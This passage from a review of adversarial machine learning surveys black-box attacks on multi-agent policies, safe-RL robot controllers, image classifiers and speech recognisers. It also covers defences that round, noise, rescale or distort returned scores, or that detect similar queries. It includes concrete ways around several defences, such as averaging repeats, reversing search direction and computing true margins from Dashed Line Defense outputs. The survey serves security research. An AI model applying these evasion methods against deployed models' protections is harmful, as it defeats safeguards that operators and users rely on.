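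The second attack, Hadamard, adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's observation without reading it. The patterns are perpendicular to one another; for two agents whose observations have four values each, they could be (ε, ε, ε, ε) and (ε, −ε, ε, −ε).

Andam and colleagues tested Hadamard and Misalign on 22 tasks and compared them with the most damaging of several kinds of random noise. Hadamard consistently beat noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but was hardly better in several StarCraft battles. Misalign did almost as much damage as a white-box attack in two of those battles. In 6 of the 10 foraging tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attack that learns to imitate the victims from their observations and actions. Observations from 1,000 steps could be enough to train Misalign. Both attacks exploit the team's need to coordinate, so they would not apply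 directly to a single policy.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked policies trained to earn reward while obeying safety limits. The attacker has 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a similar environment to practise in, but does not query the victim. From these the attacker trains three models:

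- a substitute policy, which predicts the action for an altered observation;
- a model of the environment, which predicts the next observation after that action;
- a safety model, which rates how far the predicted observation departs from the safe recordings.

The attacker follows gradients through all three to find a perturbation, then applies it to the real victim. In simulation, the attack caused more safety violations than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size. In 7 of them, it also beat two attacks that had access to the victim's own estimates of reward and safety cost.

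The experiments also show that the return can be the wrong score for finding unsafe behavior. In a driving task, the average number of steps above the speed limit rose from almost none to about 12 per episode, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. In a drone task, larger perturbations raised the safety cost from 9 to 256, but the return under attack also rose, from 829 to 964, so an attacker trying to lower the return would have ranked the most dangerous perturbations as the weakest.

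A total safety cost can also mislead, because it depends on how long the episode lasts. In another drone task, the share of steps with a violation rose from 9% to 26% as the perturbations grew, but the total cost fell for the larger ones because the attack ended most episodes early.

Fan and colleagues also tested the attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of 5 runs with random noise of the same maximum size and none of 20 runs without an attack. The attack altered the list of numbers that the robot's software computes from its camera image and speed, so an attacker would need access to that software. The test does not show that altering the scene in front of the camera would work.

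## Defences that withhold, round or disturb the score

A score-guided attack compares the scores of two slightly different inputs. A model's operator can hinder the attack without retraining the model by making that comparison less informative: withholding the score, rounding it, adding noise to it or to the input, or distorting it so that it misleads the search. The operator can instead return the true score and watch for long runs of nearly identical queries.

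### Withholding and rounding

Withholding the score takes the most information away from the attacker, but ordinary users lose the score too. A company that has people check doubtful transcripts needs it to find them, and *Random Logit Scaling* gives medical decisions as another case where users rely on the confidence value.

Rounding the score inconveniences users less than withholding it. An attacker can get past rounding by taking longer steps or by adding noise to the input. Suppose the true score is 0.874 and the service returns 0.87. If small random changes to the input move the score up and down with a standard deviation of 0.01, the service returns values such as 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88, and their average over many queries approaches 0.874. An operator who adds noise before rounding therefore undoes much of the benefit of rounding.

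### How noise hides a small step

Suppose a step lowers the true score by 0.001, and the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score it returns. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014. The comparison picks the wrong sign with probability

Φ(−0.001 / 0.014) ≈ 47%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The attacker does hardly better than by tossing a coin.

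Sending each version n times and averaging the scores divides the noise by √n. To pick the wrong sign only 5% of the time, the attacker needs

n = 2 × (1.645 × 0.01 / 0.001)² ≈ 541.

The table gives the number of repeats, rounded up, for this step and for one that changes the score ten times as much.

| Change in score | Wrong sign without repeats | Repeats per version for 5% errors | Repeats per version for 1% errors |
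|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47% | 542 | 1,083 |
| 0.01 | 24% | 6 | 11 |

At 542 repeats, SimBA's average of 1,665 queries per ImageNet photograph would become about 900,000.

If a larger perturbation is allowed, the attacker can use fewer queries by adding the step to one copy of the input, subtracting it from another, and keeping the version with the better score. The true scores of these two versions differ by 0.002, so the attacker chooses correctly 56% of the time. Out of 100 steps, about 56 help and 44 hurt, for a net gain of 11 or 12 steps. The attack then takes about nine times as many steps as without noise, and about 20,000 queries instead of 1,665. The perturbation is only about three times as long, because the steps are perpendicular to each other. Noise therefore protects best when the limit on the perturbation is tight.

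Noise affects SimBA's usual rule more because the rule compares each new score with the lowest recorded so far. Among 100 noisy scores for the same picture, the lowest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too low. Here that error is 0.025, as much as 25 good steps would lower the score, so SimBA then rejects most good steps unless the attacker measures the current picture again.

### Tests of random noise

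Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that even slight noise on the input could neutralise most query-based attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that such results overestimated the protection because attackers can take larger trial steps. An NES attack almost never failed when its trial steps were the same size as the noise. On an undefended ImageNet model, however, making the steps five times as large raised the failure rate of NES from 5% to 23%.

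Qin and colleagues also proved that the probability of a wrong sign is at most

2Lν√d / |h|,

where L is the steepest slope of the score, ν the standard deviation of the noise on each input value, d the number of values and h the true change in the score. The formula shows why the noise has to be large compared with the attacker's steps. But it is an upper limit on how often noise misleads the attacker, and a guarantee of protection would need a lower limit, as *Dashed Line Defense* points out.

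They tested attacks including SimBA and Square Attack, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 255, and allowing 10,000 queries per picture. The attacker knew about the noise and could average up to ten repeats. SimBA's success rate fell from 96% to 45% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 39% on ImageNet. Square Attack, which takes much larger steps, fell only from 98% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 90% on ImageNet.

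Averaging helped SimBA much less on large images than on small ones. In a separate test with a fixed total of 10,000 queries, averaging over ten repeats raised its success rate from 35% to 60% on CIFAR-10, but only from 11% to 13% on ImageNet.

The noise lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. It can also cause the same image to receive different labels on different queries. Combining stronger noise with adversarial training cut SimBA's success rate to 9% and 5%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 58%.

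Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, moved the noise to the model's intermediate layers to hinder decision-based attacks as well. The defence is still vulnerable to averaging. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that, on CIFAR-10, ten repeats per query raised Square Attack's success rate against it from 59% to 72%.

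### Random scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* introduces a defence that multiplies all of a model's logits by a random positive number, drawn afresh for every query. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the probabilities do. If there are only two labels and their logits differ by 1, the top label's probability is 0.73. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers this to 0.62, and a multiplier of 3 raises it to 0.95.

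Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 model fell from 100% to 43% with multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Averaging ten repeats raised the success rate only from 36% to 43% in a test with 1,000 iterations. One reason may be that about 99% of the multipliers exceed 10, so the service returns nearly 100% confidence for almost every picture, which is close to withholding the score. Consistent with this explanation, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.5%, which is also the model's error rate.

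The paper assumes that the service returns the scaled logits. An attacker could therefore cancel the multiplier without averaging, by dividing the gap between the first and second logits by the gap between the first and third. Logits of 5, 4 and 1 give a ratio of 1/4 whatever the multiplier is, and the ratio reaches zero when the top two labels tie. The paper's adaptive attack uses averaging instead.

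### Scores that point the wrong way

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, divides the range of possible margins between the top two labels' scores into intervals. Within each interval, its simplest version reports a larger margin as the true margin shrinks. An attacker who knows this can search for larger reported margins instead. In a later version, AAA-sine, the reported margin rises with the true margin in some parts of the range and falls in others, so that neither searching for smaller margins nor searching for larger ones works throughout.

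*Random Logit Scaling* defeats AAA-sine with an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. On CIFAR-10, the reversals raised Square Attack's success rate from 46% to 81%, but they also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

*Dashed Line Defense*, published in February 2026, tries to stop attackers from benefiting from these reversals. It also divides the margins into intervals, of length τ, but splits each interval into narrow bands that alternate between two formulas. If r is the distance of the true margin from the bottom of its interval, the service returns a margin that lies above the bottom by

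hτ + (1 − h)r in one set of bands, and hτ − hr in the other.

With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 5.0 appears as 0.30, 4.9 appears as 5.23, and 4.7 appears as 0.39. An attacker trying to lower the margin from 5.0 rejects both 4.9 and 4.7 because they appear larger than 0.30. An attacker who searches for larger margins instead gets stuck in a similar way.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images that each model had classified correctly, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries per image. The attacks were the standard Square Attack and three versions for an attacker who suspects a defence. One version reverses direction, one accepts worse candidates half the time, and one uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates less and less often. The table gives success rates, and "best version" means the most successful of the four attacks.

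| Model | No defence, usual attack | Dashed Line Defense, usual attack | Dashed Line Defense, best version | AAA-sine, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% | 63.2% |
| RegNet-Y | 96.9% | 23.6% | 33.7% | 58.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 84.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |

Simulated annealing was the best version against Dashed Line Defense on all three models, but it is a weak attack. On the undefended WideResNet-50 it succeeded on only 41.9% of the pictures, so the defence barely reduced its success rate. A better search might succeed more often.

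An attacker who knows τ and h would not need a better search, because one query is enough to calculate the true margin, even without knowing where the bands lie. The two formulas never return the same margin, except at the bottom of an interval. Measured from that point, one returns values up to 1.8 and the other returns values from 1.8 upwards. A returned margin of 0.30 must therefore come from the formula with the lower range, which gives a true margin of r = (1.8 − 0.30) / 0.3 = 5.0. The defence thus depends on keeping τ and h secret, or on rounding the scores enough to spoil the calculation. The published tests do not include this attack. The paper does reject a randomised version of the defence, because an attacker could defeat it by repeating each query about five times.

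Ordinary users still get the same labels, but the stated confidence can be badly wrong. For example, the scores for a picture with a margin of 5.0 look almost tied.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, calculate misleading probabilities for every query. The operator works out which changes to the input would lower the true margin, then alters the returned probabilities slightly so that the gradient of their margin points in another direction. The top label stays the same, and repeating a query gives the same answer.

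With 1,000 queries per image and an L∞ limit of 0.05, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 model fell from 99% to 31%, SignHunter's from 99% to 15% and Bandits' from 98% to 28%. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, Square Attack's fell from 98% to 34% and Bandits' from 76% to 22%. AAA did better against Square Attack on ViT-B/16, reducing its success rate to 27%.

Javeri and colleagues tested two attacks for an attacker who knows of the defence, both built on Square Attack. On ViT-B/16, the attack that averages ten repeats succeeded on 24% of the pictures, and the one that reverses direction succeeded on 30%. The ordinary attack succeeded on 34%, and an informed attacker could use it instead. Averaging was bound to do badly because nine of every ten queries return a score the attacker already has. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how the defence would perform against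 a search designed around it.

It is also unclear why the defence works so well. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the direction given by the returned scores differed from the true one by an average of 25 to 28 degrees. At 28 degrees, if both margins were linear, a random step would have the wrong sign in about 16% of cases (28/180), far less often than in the noise example. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles do not prove what causes the protection. The returned probabilities may also jump between neighbouring pictures, which would mislead a search in a way the angles don't capture.

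The defence adds about 15% to the time per query and distorts the probabilities more than competing defences do. On ImageNet, the changes to the individual probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise. On average, then, 0.29 of the probability moved from some labels to others under this defence.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to catch attackers while they are still searching. They also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks meant to evade this detection. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design. The operator reduces each query to a short list of features and compares it with the stored ones. If the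 new query is too similar to a stored one, the operator rejects it or bans the account. One such detector, Blacklight, has cut the success rate of strong attacks to as low as 0%.

The similarity threshold is hard to set. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, and that an attacker can adjust the size and direction of each step to stay just below the threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* cites security camera stills as an example of harmless near-duplicates, and reports evading Blacklight with a modified decision-based attack. It suggests flagging accounts that send many queries for which the top two labels are almost equally likely, since attackers work close to the boundary between labels.

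*MalProtect* (2023) tested query detection on malware classifiers instead of image classifiers. A black-box attack that altered randomly chosen features evaded earlier detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded the paper's own detector at most about 18% of the time.

### Speech recognisers

The tests of noise, scaling and distorted scores described above all used image classifiers. The speech experiments tested smoothing, resampling and added noise on finished adversarial audio. Fang and colleagues had made their audio without querying the target, and Carlini and Wagner had used gradients. These experiments do not show what happens when a defence interferes with every comparison during a score-guided search.

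Noise might reduce accuracy more in speech services than in image services. If the typical amplitude of the speech is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 leaves an SNR of only 14 dB, which could cause transcription errors. Quieter noise might be enough to disrupt an attack, though, because audio attackers make smaller changes than image attackers do. FakeBob, for example, never changed a sample by more than 0.002.

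Query detection looks more promising. Two natural recordings of "turn the light off" differ in almost every sample, whereas successive trials in a SimBA attack are nearly identical. An operator could therefore set a strict similarity threshold with few false alarms, unless an app often sends the same file twice. This makes detection worth testing on speech, but doesn't show that it works there.

### Policies

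Detecting similar queries works poorly for policies, because successive frames of a game are nearly identical even without an attack. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) instead detects observations that do not fit the preceding ones. It trains one network to reconstruct normal sequences of observations. If the reconstruction differs too much from the latest observation, a second network estimates the true observation and passes that to the policy.

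The defence was tested on five simulated robots, with two policies for each. In one case, an attack had cut a walking robot's reward to 187, and the defence restored it to 4,772, about its normal level. In another, the defence raised a four-legged robot's reward only from −157 to 1,042, compared with more than 5,500 without an attack. When there was no attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their usual reward.

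Xiong and colleagues compared detection and denoising with alternating training, a method Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 that trains the policy and an attacking network in turn. For policies trained with PPO, alternating training kept more reward under the worst attack on four of the five robots. Detection and denoising kept more reward without an attack, also on four of the five.

Two of the four attacks calculated perturbations from the policy or its estimate of future reward, one followed a planner's harmful actions, and one trained an attacking network on the reward. None was a score-based query attack with a budget. When the attacks also took the defence into account, the reward fell by up to 28% in some cases but rose by up to 63% in others. An informed attacker could have kept the original attack wherever the new one did worse, so the average effect in these tests understates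 the danger.

SimBA would be a useful further test because it did great damage to undefended policies in *SEBA*. If the attacker searches on a saved copy of the policy, a detector in the robot receives only the finished perturbation, not the hundreds of trials that produced it.

### Attacks that do not need the score

Random scaling and Dashed Line Defense never change the predicted label, and both papers acknowledge that they do not stop decision-based attacks. An attacker who finds the scores useless can ignore them and make more queries. On Google Cloud Vision in 2019, a decision-based attack succeeded about a third as often as SimBA with the same number of calls. Withholding the scores would therefore have reduced the success rate at that number of calls, but not to zero, and allowing more calls would have narrowed the gap.

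Decision-based attacks can evade a defence that looks for similar queries, even though they need so many queries that a limit on similar ones should hurt them most. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents a label-only image attack that varies its queries at random, and Blacklight, with its official ImageNet settings, never detected it. The attack also ran against real online services.

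Speech services that return only text can also be attacked. Occam needed only their transcripts. ZQ-Attack prepared its audio without querying them, so neither distorted scores nor a query detector would have affected its search. When a policy returns continuous movements, those movements can guide the attacker, and the operator cannot hide them from anyone who can watch the robot.
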